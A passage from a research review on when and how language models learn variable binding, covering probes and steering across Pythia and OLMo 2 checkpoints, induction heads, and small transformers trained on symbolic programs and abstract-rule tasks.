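Ravulapalli and Chadha ran their word-pair test ("lock: balance", then distracting tokens, then "The task for lock is:") on Pythia models of five sizes, mostly with six pairs. Choosing at random from all 25 possible answers would be right 4% of the time, and choosing at random from the six in the list would be right 16.7% of the time. Ravulapalli and Chadha use the second, stricter baseline, 1/K for K pairs, because a model could reach it by remembering which words were in the list without linking them to their partners.

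At each checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict the right word from the model's middle-layer vector at the end of the question, then tested the probe on new trials.

| Pythia model | Checkpoints | Correlation of probe accuracy with training step | Final probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 9 | −0.24 | near the baseline |
| 410M | 10 | 0.47 | near the baseline |
| 1B | 14 | 0.89 | 0.65–0.71 |
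| 1.4B | 7 | 1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
| 6.9B | 7 | 0.96 | 0.65–0.71 |

The correlation compares rankings, so 1.00 means that accuracy rose at every checkpoint. Seven results in random order would have a 1 in 2,520 chance of steadily rising or steadily falling. However, each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before, so accuracy that drifted randomly could also produce a high correlation. The final accuracy of the three larger models, about four times the baseline, is better evidence that the binding became readable.

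The OLMo 2 results are weaker. Probe accuracy rose to 2.33 times the baseline in the 1B model and 1.58 times in the 13B model. The 7B model showed no trend, but its six checkpoints stopped at 34 billion tokens. Ravulapalli and Chadha have not released the code for these probes, so nobody else can check how they chose the layer or built the trials.

The model's own answers improved much less than the probe's. The table shows 400 trials with six pairs at each of four Pythia-1.4B checkpoints.

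| Tokens read (billions) | Model's answers correct (%) | Model's errors on which the probe was right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.5 | 23 |
| 17 | 19.8 | 23 |
| 67 | 23.5 | 51 |
| 300 | 32.0 | 83 |

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether the model learns to represent the binding before it learns to use it. Using a criterion they had set in advance, they found no clear difference between when probe accuracy and the model's accuracy at using the binding began to rise, though the two reached different levels. The probe was already above the baseline at the first checkpoint, so the test can't show when its accuracy began to rise.

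### Why a model may not use readable information

Ravulapalli and Chadha put their example of the model that always chooses A in terms of information. Call the right word *Z*, the model's final vector *R*, its scores for the possible words *S*, and the word with the highest score *Ẑ*. The model computes *S* from *R* and *Ẑ* from *S*, and each step can lose information about *Z* but can't add any. If *H* is the remaining uncertainty, then

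*H*(*Z* | *R*) ≤ *H*(*Z* | *S*) ≤ *H*(*Z* | *Ẑ*)

If a probe is more accurate than the model's answers, there is a gap between the two ends of this chain, but the gap may arise at either step. In the example, it arises only at the second step.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tried to locate the gap in Pythia-1.4B by training one classifier on the final vector and another on the 25 scores. They compared the classifiers by log loss, which penalises giving the right word a low probability. On the 193 trials that the fully trained model got wrong, the difference was 0.007 in favour of the scores, with a 95% interval from −0.162 to 0.179. So they found no sign that the vector contained anything the scores lacked.

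However, this is weak evidence that the vector and the scores contain the same information, because both classifiers did about as well as guessing among the six words in the list. The classifier trained on the vector got 14% of these trials right, and the one trained on the scores got 18%. Both had only 20 training examples per word and were tested on prompts with new wording.

The binding was harder to read from the last layer than from earlier ones. In Pythia-1.4B, the probe on the last layer reached about 38%, and the probe on the best layer scored 32 points higher. The last layers prepare the next-token prediction and may store the binding in a less readable form, so the lower score doesn't prove that the model lost the information.

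In many of the errors late in training, the model also gave the right word a much lower probability than the word it chose. When the model was wrong after 2 billion tokens, its chosen word was typically 19 times as probable as the right one. By the end of training, the ratio had fallen to five, but the right word was still the model's second choice in only 43 of the 193 errors.

In their earlier preprint, Ravulapalli and colleagues found no drop in how strongly later layers respond to the binding when the model fails. Ravulapalli and Chadha also compared how much of the binding a probe could read from directions that strongly affect the output and from those that best separate the possible words. At 1B and 1.4B, the amount read from the output directions decreased relative to the other set during training, but at 6.9B the trend went slightly the other way. Why the model fails on these trials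 is still unknown.

### Steering towards the probe's answer

The experiment on the OLMo 2 base model showed that the probe's answer can improve the model's answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha repeated this kind of steering at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, with a shift half as long as the vector.

Steering corrected 1.9% of the 1.4B model's errors early in training and 66.8% at the end. For the 6.9B model, the rate rose from 15.8% to 51.1%. These rates leave out the correct answers that steering made wrong. With those included, steering lowered the 1.4B model's overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% after 17 billion tokens of training, but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end.

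The benefit could have grown because the probe predicted the right word more often, or because the later layers responded more strongly to the shift. To help distinguish these explanations, Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried steering towards the known right answer and steering in a random direction.

| Model | Tokens read (billions) | Errors | Corrected: known answer | Corrected: probe's answer | Corrected: random direction |
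|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 324 | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 17 | 298 | 239 (80%) | 56 (19%) | 12 (4%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 300 | 271 | 241 (89%) | 174 (64%) | 21 (8%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2 | 221 | 29 (13%) | 18 (8%) | 5 (2%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 17 | 214 | 98 (46%) | 35 (16%) | 7 (3%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 300 | 182 | 159 (87%) | 100 (55%) | 15 (8%) |

In the 1.4B model, steering towards the known answer already corrected 80% of errors after 17 billion tokens. The two shifts were identical whenever the probe was right, so the probe must have named the wrong word on at least 183 of those 298 errors. Most of this model's later growth probably came from a better probe. Ravulapalli and Chadha are more cautious, because they saved only totals, not each trial's result. In the 6.9B model, steering towards the known answer also improved a lot, so both explanations may apply.

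Steering towards the known answer worked early in training, which also limits what steering can show about binding. After 17 billion tokens, the 1.4B model could barely do the task, yet a shift towards the right word usually made the model produce it. The shift may only raise the score of a word that the probe or the researcher has already chosen. Steering therefore shows that these directions affect the output, but not that the model normally uses them to look up a partner.

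### Two sets of figures

The preprint also reports a second implementation of the experiment, run on Pythia-1.4B with entirely separate analysis code. Its probe accuracy rises from 0.261 to 0.972, whereas the main probes end at 0.65–0.71. The model's own accuracy reaches 0.610, compared with 0.323 in the steering test.

The preprint doesn't explain the difference. The distracting tokens may be one cause, since a reimplementation for the earlier preprint left them out. The patterns common to both implementations are more trustworthy than any particular percentage. In both, probe accuracy rises during training and ends well above the model's own accuracy, and neither shows a clear rise at 410M.

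### From names to order of mention

The other checkpoint study, *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026), examines how a model finds the fact it needs to answer a question. Zhou gives a model facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear" and measures how its vector at the end of the prompt changes when the question switches from Alice to Bob. In finished models, the vector mainly reflected the order of the facts, not the name in the question.

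To separate a name's position from its fact's position, Zhou used lists such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", where Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. Across three models, the vector for a question about Carol matched the pattern for the second fact in 96–99% of cases. Zhou also calculated the average difference between the vectors for questions about two positions, then added it to the vector for a question about a new list of four facts. This moved the answer to the intended fact 84% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma 3 4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B, while random changes almost never did. The result fits the circuit in Llama-7B, which also retrieves an object by its position.

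After 17 billion tokens, OLMo 2 7B was right 24.9% of the time with four possible answers, about what guessing would give. In the model's checkpoints, the vectors at first depended on the person in the question. By 42 billion tokens they followed the order of the facts, although the model could not yet answer reliably.

This timing may explain why Ravulapalli and Chadha found no trend in OLMo 2 7B, because their checkpoints stopped at 34 billion tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, the probe's accuracy on the questions the model got wrong was still 23% after 17 billion tokens but had reached 51% after 67 billion, so it began to rise in roughly the same period. But the two models come from different families and were measured differently, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

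Other recent studies are related to this question but don't answer it. *Mixing Mechanisms* examines binding in nine models from 2B to 72B, but only after training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) follows four sizes of OLMo 2 through pretraining, but it tests comparisons that depend on stored facts, such as which country is larger. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) measures entity tracking at checkpoints in a small model trained for ten passes over 10 million tokens. Accuracy fluctuated between 20% and 40% without stabilizing, but little can be concluded from this about ordinary pretraining because the training text was so small and mostly dialogue.

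### Induction heads form much earlier

To detect induction heads, researchers give a model a random sequence of tokens twice and measure how strongly each head attends, during the repeat, to the token that came next the first time. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, used this measure on 35 models and found that two training settings predict when the heads form:

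number of steps = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

Here *B* is the batch size (passages per update) and *C* is the context size (tokens per passage). Doubling the batch size makes the heads form after about 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens, because each step uses twice as many tokens. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed times. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no detectable difference.

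Pythia used batches of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens each. With these values, the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens, which is less than 0.3% of the full run. Earlier studies put the range across models at 64 million to 3 billion tokens. The earliest checkpoints of the original OLMo models probably come too late to show the change.

So induction heads should be present in every Pythia model before step 1,000. Yet at that step Pythia-1.4B scored only at chance in the binding test, and the 160M and 410M models showed almost no sign of binding when probed, even after 300 billion tokens of training. Induction heads alone are therefore not enough for this kind of binding.

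The test's format suggests why. The prompt ends with a colon, and a colon follows the first word of every pair, so a simple induction head that looks for earlier colons would find six equally good matches. To choose between them, the model has to use the word "lock", which comes earlier in the question.

Induction heads could still be necessary for binding, either as parts of the later circuit or as a step towards it. No published study appears to test this. Researchers could remove the heads at each checkpoint and see whether binding accuracy falls, or delay their formation during training and see whether binding also appears later.

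### Is there a minimum size?

The Pythia probes suggest a threshold between 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Feng and Steinhardt also found a difference by model size when they looked for binding IDs in the Pythia and LLaMA families. In a test with three people and three countries, they changed the IDs so that the model should assign each person another's country. Larger models' answers followed the change more reliably. They report binding IDs in every "sufficiently large" model of both families but don't give a cutoff.

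But a small model could have binding IDs and still fail this test. The passage puts Alice in the capital of France, and the model has to answer "Paris", so it must also know that Paris is the capital. If it doesn't, changing the markers can't produce the expected answer.

Much smaller models succeed on an easier test. Pythia-410M matched human accuracy on Drożdż and Heilbron's two-choice questions, where the easiest stories contain a single object that stays in one place. Ravulapalli and colleagues also found that difficulty mattered. The probe did no better than the baseline in Pythia-410M with eight pairs and distracting tokens, but their reimplementation could read the binding in all eight models it covered, including one with about half a billion parameters, when there were four pairs and no distraction.

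A model with 410 million parameters may therefore be able to bind a few things but not six or eight. If so, the minimum model size for binding depends on how many things must be bound. Testing each Pythia model with two, three, four and more pairs would show whether the number of pairs a model can bind grows gradually with its size.

### Do larger models keep improving?

Larger models mostly did better on the stories. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose with each increase in model size, from 53.5% at 70M to 89.6% at 12B, and each doubling in size raised the odds of a right answer by about a third. Larger models also lost less accuracy on harder stories. In OLMo 2, accuracy fell by 18 points from the easiest level to the hardest at 1B, but by only 7 points at 13B.

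The results of the word-pair test are less regular. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested finished models with eight pairs, so the chance baseline is 0.125. The last column shows how often the probe identified the right partner when they kept the list fixed and asked about each entity in turn.

| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.226 | 0.300 |
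| Pythia-1.4B | 0.259 | 0.714 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.374 | 0.662 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.230 | 0.379 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.173 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.447 | 0.543 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.356 | 0.343 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.571 | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.979 | 0.978 |

In both the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, the smallest model did worst, but larger models were not always more accurate. Pythia-6.9B was less accurate than Pythia-1.4B, and Qwen2.5-3B less accurate than Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each size is represented by a single training run, so some of this could be chance. With six pairs, the probes did about equally well on the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B Pythia models, so the drop at 6.9B may also depend on the details of the test.

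Models of about the same size also differ widely. OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, scored 0.535, twice Pythia-1.4B's score, although the probe did almost equally well in both (0.752 and 0.714). Among the base models of about 7 billion parameters, OLMo 2 scored 0.687 and Pythia 0.230. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B scored only 0.273, so training on a lot of code doesn't guarantee a good result on this test. But on the boxes task, accuracy rose with size throughout the Llama 2 and Code Llama families. That task includes updating, and its prompt contains worked examples, so larger models may do better on it for reasons other than binding.

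### Separating size from data

The Pythia models vary in size but share the same training data. OLMo 2 and Qwen differ from Pythia in architecture and in the amount and kind of training text. A fair comparison would need models trained for the purpose, for instance at 400 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, each with a small and a large amount of text and with and without code. Each combination would need several runs, because the uneven results above could come from differences between runs.

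The models trained on less text would also need to complete their own training schedules. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which can itself improve a model, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not equivalent to a finished model trained on the same amount of text.

Researchers can still use the existing checkpoints to test a narrower question, whether a fixed amount of training computation produces better binding in a large model or a small one. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By step 21,000, after about 44 billion tokens, Pythia-6.9B had therefore used about as much computation as Pythia-1B used over its full 300 billion. Both checkpoints are public, so running the same binding test on them would require no new training.

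## How does a network learn to bind variables, step by step?

The Pythia and OLMo 2 checkpoints show roughly when binding appears but little about how it forms. The process is easier to follow in a small network trained only on a binding task. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained such a network from random weights on short computer programs. The training data included no ordinary text or real code.

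Each program has 16 lines that set a variable equal to something, and a final line that asks for one variable's value. The variables are single letters. A line sets its variable equal either to a digit or to a variable from an earlier line. Here is a shorter program of the same kind:

| Line | Text | Value of the variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | k = 4 | 4 |
| 2 | m = k | 4 |
| 3 | b = 8 | 8 |
| 4 | q = b | 8 |
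| 5 | t = m | 4 |
| 6 | z = q | 8 |
| 7 | #z: | ? |

Line 6 sets z to q, line 4 sets q to b, and line 3 sets b to 8, so z is 8. This chain has three steps, or hops. The variables k, m and t form a second, unrelated chain, included as a distraction. In the real programs, the queried chain has one to four hops, and distracting lines can also branch off it.

A question with several hops requires more than the lookups in the simplified boxes task, because the network has to combine several links. But Wu and colleagues' task doesn't seem to involve updating, since no variable receives a second value in the sample programs they print.

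The network is a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters. Wu and colleagues trained it on 450,000 programs, going through them 15 times in about 105,000 weight updates, and tested it on 49,000 other programs.

### Guessing, a shortcut, then a general method

Wu and colleagues divide the training into three phases, with periods of rapid change between them.

| Training steps | Accuracy | How the network answers |
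|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | about 12% | guesses a digit |
| 1,200–14,000 | 56% | takes the digit on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000–105,400 | 99%, later over 99.9% | follows the chain |

In the first phase, the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was 12%. Picking at random from the five or six digits in a typical program would have been right at least a fifth of the time, so the network was apparently not even doing that.

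Accuracy then jumped to 56%. The network was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. In the example above, it would answer 4, which is wrong for z but right for t. It also did better on longer chains, which suggests it wasn't following them, since longer chains should be harder to follow.

The network relied on this shortcut until it had seen the whole training set about twice. Then accuracy rose again, and by the end it depended little on how long the chain was or where the answer appeared in the program.

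Six runs from different random starting weights went through the same phases at similar times. In another run, Wu and colleagues left 10% of the letter-digit combinations out of training. The network learned the task just as well, so it had not memorized which digits go with which letters.

### Why the shortcut pays

The first line of a program always contains a digit, because no earlier variable exists to refer to. Each later line has a 30% chance of containing a digit, which starts a new chain, and a 70% chance of extending an existing chain. The generator picks each existing chain with probability proportional to the cube of that chain's length.

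After line 3 in the example, the chain that starts at k has two steps and the one that starts at b has one. The generator is eight times as likely (2³ to 1³) to extend k's chain as b's, but in the example it extends b's. If it had extended k's chain, the odds at the next line would have been 27 to 1. A chain that starts early tends to grow much longer than the others, and its digit is on the first or second line.

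The generator chooses the question by the same rule, so the question is usually about a long chain. Wu and colleagues then discard programs until all four hop counts are equally common, which weakens the pattern but doesn't remove it. The shortcut helps least with one-hop questions, whose digit can be on any line.

They chose the cube to block a different shortcut. In early experiments with simpler programs, networks could succeed by answering with the digit from the longest chain. Creating several long chains in each program prevented this, but it also made the top of the program a good place to look for the answer.

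### How the trained network finds the value

Wu and colleagues used activation patching to find out where the value travels. In the example, the second run would use a program with "b = 5" on line 3, and any vector copied from that run that changes the answer from 8 to 5 must carry the value.

When the shortcut doesn't apply, the value moves down the chain from line to line. The table shows this movement in the example program. Head 6.5 means head 5 of layer 6.

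| Movement of the value | Main heads |
|---|---|
| from "8" on line 3 to "b" on line 4 | 6.5, and to a lesser extent 7.7 |
| to "q" on line 6, then to "z" in the question | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| to the colon, where the network answers | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 works on both the second and third hops. The network therefore seems to store a variable's value in much the same form at different places in the program, so one head can read it at any of them.

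A head also needs a way to find the right line. Wu and colleagues found that the vector at the right-hand side of a line contains both the value and the name of the variable on the left. The vector at "8" on line 3 therefore contains "b" and "8". A head working at "b" on line 4 can find the earlier vector that contains the name "b" and copy its value. The vector at "b" on line 4 then contains "q" and "8", which the next hop can use.

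Wu and colleagues describe this use of the residual stream as addressable memory. In a computer, each memory cell has an address and contents. Here the variable's name acts as the address and the digit as the contents. Names occupy 26 directions in the vector, and digits occupy 10 different ones. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87% of the time.

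They also trained a probe to read the values of all the variables from the vector at the end of each line. At the best layer, it got 31% of the values right, and the full set right only 9% of the time. They suggest that the network tracks only the bindings it needs. But the network can't attend to later text, so the vectors on line 4 are the same whichever variable the last line queries, and the network has to carry values down every chain. The probe's failure is better evidence that no single vector summarizes the program, though the values could still all be present, each on its own line.

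The account is less complete for the longest chains. In four-hop programs, patching any single vector after the second line of the chain no longer changes the answer, possibly because the value travels by several routes at once. The network also did well on chains of up to 13 hops if the answer was not near the top, although resolving one hop per layer from layer 6 onwards would allow only about six hops. However, if these programs still had 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain would leave only three lines for distractors, and the network could pick the right digit fairly easily without following the chain.

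### The shortcut survives

The finished network still uses the line-1 shortcut. When the answer is on line 1, its digit reaches the final colon right after layer 1, before the network could have followed a chain. From the second phase until the end of training, patching the colon's vector right after layer 1 changed the answer more than 80% of the time. The line-2 shortcut faded as the general method developed.

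Tests on programs of unusual length support this. When the answer was on line 2 or later, accuracy stayed high for programs of 2 to 25 lines. When it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The network is least reliable on questions that the general method should handle easily, which suggests that this method did not replace the shortcut.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the network built the general method on top of the shortcut and uses it to override the shortcut when necessary. Their experiments show that the two coexist, but not that the general method depends on the shortcut. The failures on line 1 suggest instead that the two methods handle different questions. Once the shortcut answered the line 1 questions correctly, they produced almost no error, so they gave the network little training signal for learning a second way to answer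 them. Disabling the layer-1 heads that carry the first digit would show whether the general method works without them.

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, found stronger evidence that a later method can depend on an earlier one. They studied BERT, an older language model, which they fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT first learned to rely on simple cues such as shared words, which fail on pairs like "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". When the researchers searched for smaller sets of components that could do the task, the same nine attention heads were in every set, including those that relied entirely on such cues. But removing these heads from the full model made it much worse at the difficult pairs, so the better method it learned later still needed the early heads.

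A network can abandon an early strategy during training and keep part of the circuit that carried it out. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), a two-layer network learned to label handwritten characters. At first it copied the label shown beside a matching character in the context. Later it relied on labels it had memorized, but it still needed the right label to appear somewhere in the context. The first layer's role changed during the switch, while the second layer hardly changed.

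### Joining lookup to addition

A network can also reuse an earlier ability as part of a new one. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", where the answer is 36. Each problem adds two terms, and each term can be either a number or one of 12 variables. Addition is modulo 59, so totals start again from 0 after 58.

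The network learned addition first. By about step 5,000, it could add two plain numbers almost perfectly but still failed when one was a variable. It then learned to look up a variable's value between steps 5,300 and 5,400. The remaining errors mostly involved one variable in a position where it had never appeared during training, and the network corrected these between steps 14,500 and 16,000.

A modified induction head does the lookup. In the first layer, 17 attends to the "b" before it and copies that name, while the final equals sign copies "b" and 19 from the sum. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to 19 and to 17, which now carries the matching name "b". The MLP then adds 17 and 19.

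The MLP receives almost the same input whether 17 is written in the sum or comes from a variable, so the network needs only one addition mechanism. Exoo and colleagues tested this mechanism without the attention patterns that normally select the numbers, and it added 99.94% of all pairs correctly. The full network was also right 99.4% of the time on pairs they had left out of training in every form.

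### Why the lookup forms

To explain why the lookup appears, Exoo and colleagues calculate the effect of a single training update in a simplified version of the network. They assume that this network can already add and that each assigned number already carries its variable's name. The equals sign attends mostly to the number written in the sum and only slightly to everything else.

For "b + 19" with b equal to 17, let *r* be the attention on 19 and *s* the attention on 17. The MLP then gives these scores:

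score of 36 = 2*rs*, score of 38 = *r*², score of 34 = *s*²

The last two arise because the MLP also adds each number to itself. If *r* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.01, the right answer has a score of only 0.018, but doubling the attention on 17 doubles that score. More attention on another number, such as 5, would raise the score of 24. So the update that reduces the error increases attention to 17. The scores for 38 and 34 don't affect this update because, averaged over all problems, those answers are right no more often than chance.

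Averaging over the variables as well leaves a simple rule. Suppose the equals sign carries variable *v*, and an earlier number carries variable *u*. To a close approximation, the update raises the attention score between them by

1 + [*u* = *v*]

where the bracket is 1 if the two variables match and 0 if they don't. A matching number gains 2 and any other assigned number gains 1. Attention depends on the exponential of the score, so the match now receives *e*, or about 2.7, times as much attention as each of the others. Exoo and colleagues expect further updates to reduce the attention on the others.

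This explains why lookup can follow addition so quickly. Once the network can add, fetching the right number immediately improves the answer. The result explains less about how lookup would form if the network couldn't already add, because the calculation assumes that half of the mechanism exists. It also assumes that each problem contains one assignment, so there is no wrong number to fetch, and that there are far fewer variables than numbers or positions in the text. The trained network had 12 variables and only 16 positions, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the lookup term dominated in that network.

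The calculation also uses a very large update. The useful part of the gradient is proportional to *rs*, which is tiny when the network hardly attends to the right number, so Exoo and colleagues choose a learning rate that cancels this factor. With an ordinary learning rate, the network would learn the lookup slowly at first.

In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) argue that this is why binding comes late. Common surface patterns, such as the equals signs and semicolons in code, dominate the early updates and attract most of the attention. If such a symbol's attention score is 5 points above the right variable's, the variable gets about 0.7% as much attention as the symbol, and its learning signal shrinks in proportion.

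Experiments tested this in a small transformer trained on artificial code. Adding noise to the variables' gradients made the model learn to bind variables later. Blocking the gradients from the symbols or removing the symbols from the data made it learn sooner, and removing common function words had a similar effect in a small natural-language task.

Ravulapalli and Chadha's evidence from a real language model is weaker. At about step 20,000, or 42 billion tokens, the gradients in Pythia-160M began to align steadily with the direction that supports binding. But the researchers could hardly read any binding from the model even at the end of its training, so the alignment doesn't show that the model learned to bind.

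### From small networks to natural text

These experiments show that an ordinary transformer can learn to bind variables from examples alone, without a built-in memory. They also show that a long period without progress can end suddenly, and that a network can answer most questions correctly without binding anything.

These results from small networks are much weaker evidence about the order of events in pretraining. Wu and colleagues' network had only one task and saw each program 15 times, while a language model learns many things at once from text in which facts rarely appear as plainly as "b = 8". The line-1 shortcut came from how the researchers generated the programs, and all six runs used the same rule. The small networks never had to track a value that changes or objects that repeatedly swap places.

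*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) tested 13 pretrained base models on chains of this kind, with words such as "apple" in place of digits. With three chains in the prompt, the models could reliably follow only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. Qwen3-8B chose the right word 83.5% of the time for a three-line chain but only 54% of the time for a four-line chain, where guessing among the three words would score 33%. Wu and colleagues' network, which is about 200 times smaller, almost never failed on four-line chains, evidently because it was trained on this one task rather than through general pretraining.

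Qwen3-8B also works differently. It first works out which chain the question belongs to, instead of passing the word down the chain. The word stays on its original line until near layer 32 of 36, when the model copies it to the end of the prompt. *Mixing Mechanisms* found that pretrained models combine several signals to retrieve an attribute, so the name matching seen in the small networks is at most part of what large models do.

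However, pretraining seems to supply many of the parts needed to bind variables. Jin and colleagues added a LoRA with 65,537 trainable parameters at one layer of Qwen3-8B, and accuracy with two chains of 24 lines each rose from 15.5% to 99%. The LoRA changes each position's vector separately, so it can't move information between lines. The model's unchanged attention heads must do that.

They then trained the same kind of component on OLMo checkpoints. With the component, the model could follow 10.2 lines after 84 billion tokens of pretraining and 23.7 after 336 billion, compared with fewer than two at either point without it. Training the component may have taught the model part of the task, but the difference between the checkpoints must come from pretraining.

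Nobody appears to have checked whether language models temporarily rely on anything like the line-1 shortcut during training. The Pythia checkpoints would allow a simple test. If early checkpoints use a similar shortcut in the word-pair task, their wrong answers should come from the first pair in the list more often than from the others, and this preference should weaken as binding improves.

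## Which properties of the training data decide whether binding is learned?

A network may fail to learn binding, or learn it late, if it can answer its training examples correctly without binding, as the line-1 shortcut in Wu and colleagues' network suggests. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch, varying the number of examples, the size of the vocabulary, the number of rules, and how well a token's identity predicts its role. Most of the networks used the GPT-2 small architecture, with 12 layers and about 90 million parameters.

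### Abstract roles and the flip rate

Most of these experiments use a simpler task than binding. The prompt contains three tokens that follow a rule, then two new tokens, and the network has to add a third so that the new tokens follow the same rule. The table shows the two rules with ordinary words in place of Li and Webb's arbitrary tokens.

| Rule | Example | Words to complete | Right answer |
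|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | cup pen cup | map key | map |
| ABB | cup pen pen | map key | key |

Li and Webb draw the words at random for each prompt, so no single word indicates the rule. The network has to detect which earlier word the third one repeats and apply that pattern to words that were not in the example. The task resembles binding because a word's role (A or B) holds only within the prompt.

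To test whether a network represents the role separately from the word, Li and Webb average its vectors at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts, and do the same for 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same words. In a new ABA prompt, they then change the vector at the third word in every layer:

new vector = old vector − ABA average + ABB average

If the network uses an abstract role, this should make it answer "key" instead of "map" in the first example, even though the words haven't changed. The flip rate is the share of prompts in which the answer switches to the other rule's answer. A high flip rate means that the same role vector works for many words, much as Feng and Steinhardt could exchange binding IDs without changing the people or countries. A low flip rate is harder to interpret because the network may store the role in a different form for each word.

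Networks trained on diverse data infer the role with three heads in an early layer, which attend from the third word to its earlier copy. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had found similar heads in Llama 3 70B, along with later heads that predict which role comes next and retrieve the word that fills it. The experiments reproduce how a large model infers a rule but not how it applies one, because Li and Webb's networks didn't develop the later heads. Instead, they store the two query words in separate directions of the final vector, and the rule determines which word moves into the direction that produces the output.

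### Why fixed roles allow a shortcut

Suppose that in training, "cup" and "map" only fill role A, while "pen" and "key" only fill role B. The network no longer has to compare the third word with the first two, because it can learn that "cup" in third place means the answer is the first query word and "pen" in third place means it is the second.

This shortcut gives the right answer to every training prompt and every new prompt with the same roles. If the roles are exchanged, as in "pen cup pen, key map", the rule is still ABA and the right answer is "key". But a network that uses the shortcut answers "map", the second query word, because "pen" is in third place.

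Li and Webb call the share of words with a fixed role the role-token bias. As this bias rose from 0% to 100%, the flip rate fell from 98% to near zero, although accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near its maximum. With a vocabulary of 100 words, networks trained with 100% bias failed when the roles were exchanged. An ordinary test would not have distinguished these networks from ones that had learned the rule.

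The flip rate adds less to this evidence than it seems to, because Li and Webb measured it on prompts with exchanged roles. On those prompts, a network that uses the shortcut already gives the other rule's answer, so few answers are left to switch. The low flip rate and the failure on exchanged roles may therefore both result from the shortcut.

Fixed roles also did less harm when the vocabulary was large. Networks trained with 10,000 words handled exchanged roles perfectly even at 100% bias. They would have had to learn each word's role separately to use the shortcut, whereas comparing the third word with the first two works for every word.

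However, this test doesn't rule out every shortcut. A network could answer with whichever query word belongs to the same group as the third word. In "pen cup pen, key map", "pen" and "key" both had role B in training, so this method gives "key", the right answer. Prompts that put two words from the same group in different roles would show whether a network uses this shortcut.

### Examples, vocabulary and rules

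The other three properties had similarly large effects on the flip rate.

| Property varied | Setting | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples (10,000 words) | 200 | near 0% |
| | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words | 0% |
| | 100 words | 5% |
| | 500 words or more | near 100% |
| Rules (100 words) | 2 | 5% |
| | 10 | 95% |

The result for the number of examples is the weakest evidence about shortcuts, because networks trained on few examples also failed the ordinary test. Each prompt contains four different words, so a network trained on 200 prompts had seen at most 800 of the 10,000 words and had never seen most of the words in the test.

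The vocabulary result is more informative, since networks trained with 100 words passed the ordinary test despite a flip rate of 5%. They can't simply have memorized the prompts, because even 50 words allow about 11 million prompts, and Li and Webb trained on 2 million. Li and Webb attribute the success to simple statistics of individual tokens, but without role bias no individual token predicts the rule. The networks must have compared words somehow, perhaps by learning to recognize a repeated "cup" separately from a repeated "pen", which would be feasible with 50 words but difficult with 10,000.

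The comparison of rules changes both their number and their length. The two rules are patterns of three words, whereas the ten have five words each, such as ABCBA. Longer patterns might favour an abstract solution even if there were only two of them.

Two of the figures also seem inconsistent. In the vocabulary experiment, a network trained with 100 words and no role bias had a flip rate of 5%. The flip rate without bias was 98% in the bias experiment, whose published training curves are also for 100 words. The 98% may have been measured with a larger vocabulary or later in training.

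### The late switch

With a small vocabulary, the flip rate depends heavily on when it is measured, because the network still learns the abstract solution, but later. Li and Webb took most of their flip rates when a network first reached 95% accuracy. With 50 or 100 words, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued well past that point. With 50 words, it took about 6.5 times as many steps to rise as accuracy did.

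A much smaller network, with two layers and half a million parameters, skipped the early phase. When it reached 95% accuracy, its flip rate was already 96%, compared with 0% for the 12-layer network at the same accuracy. It did need more training to reach that accuracy. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacks the capacity for the statistical solution. So a larger model isn't always quicker to learn an abstract solution, at least when its data contain few different words.

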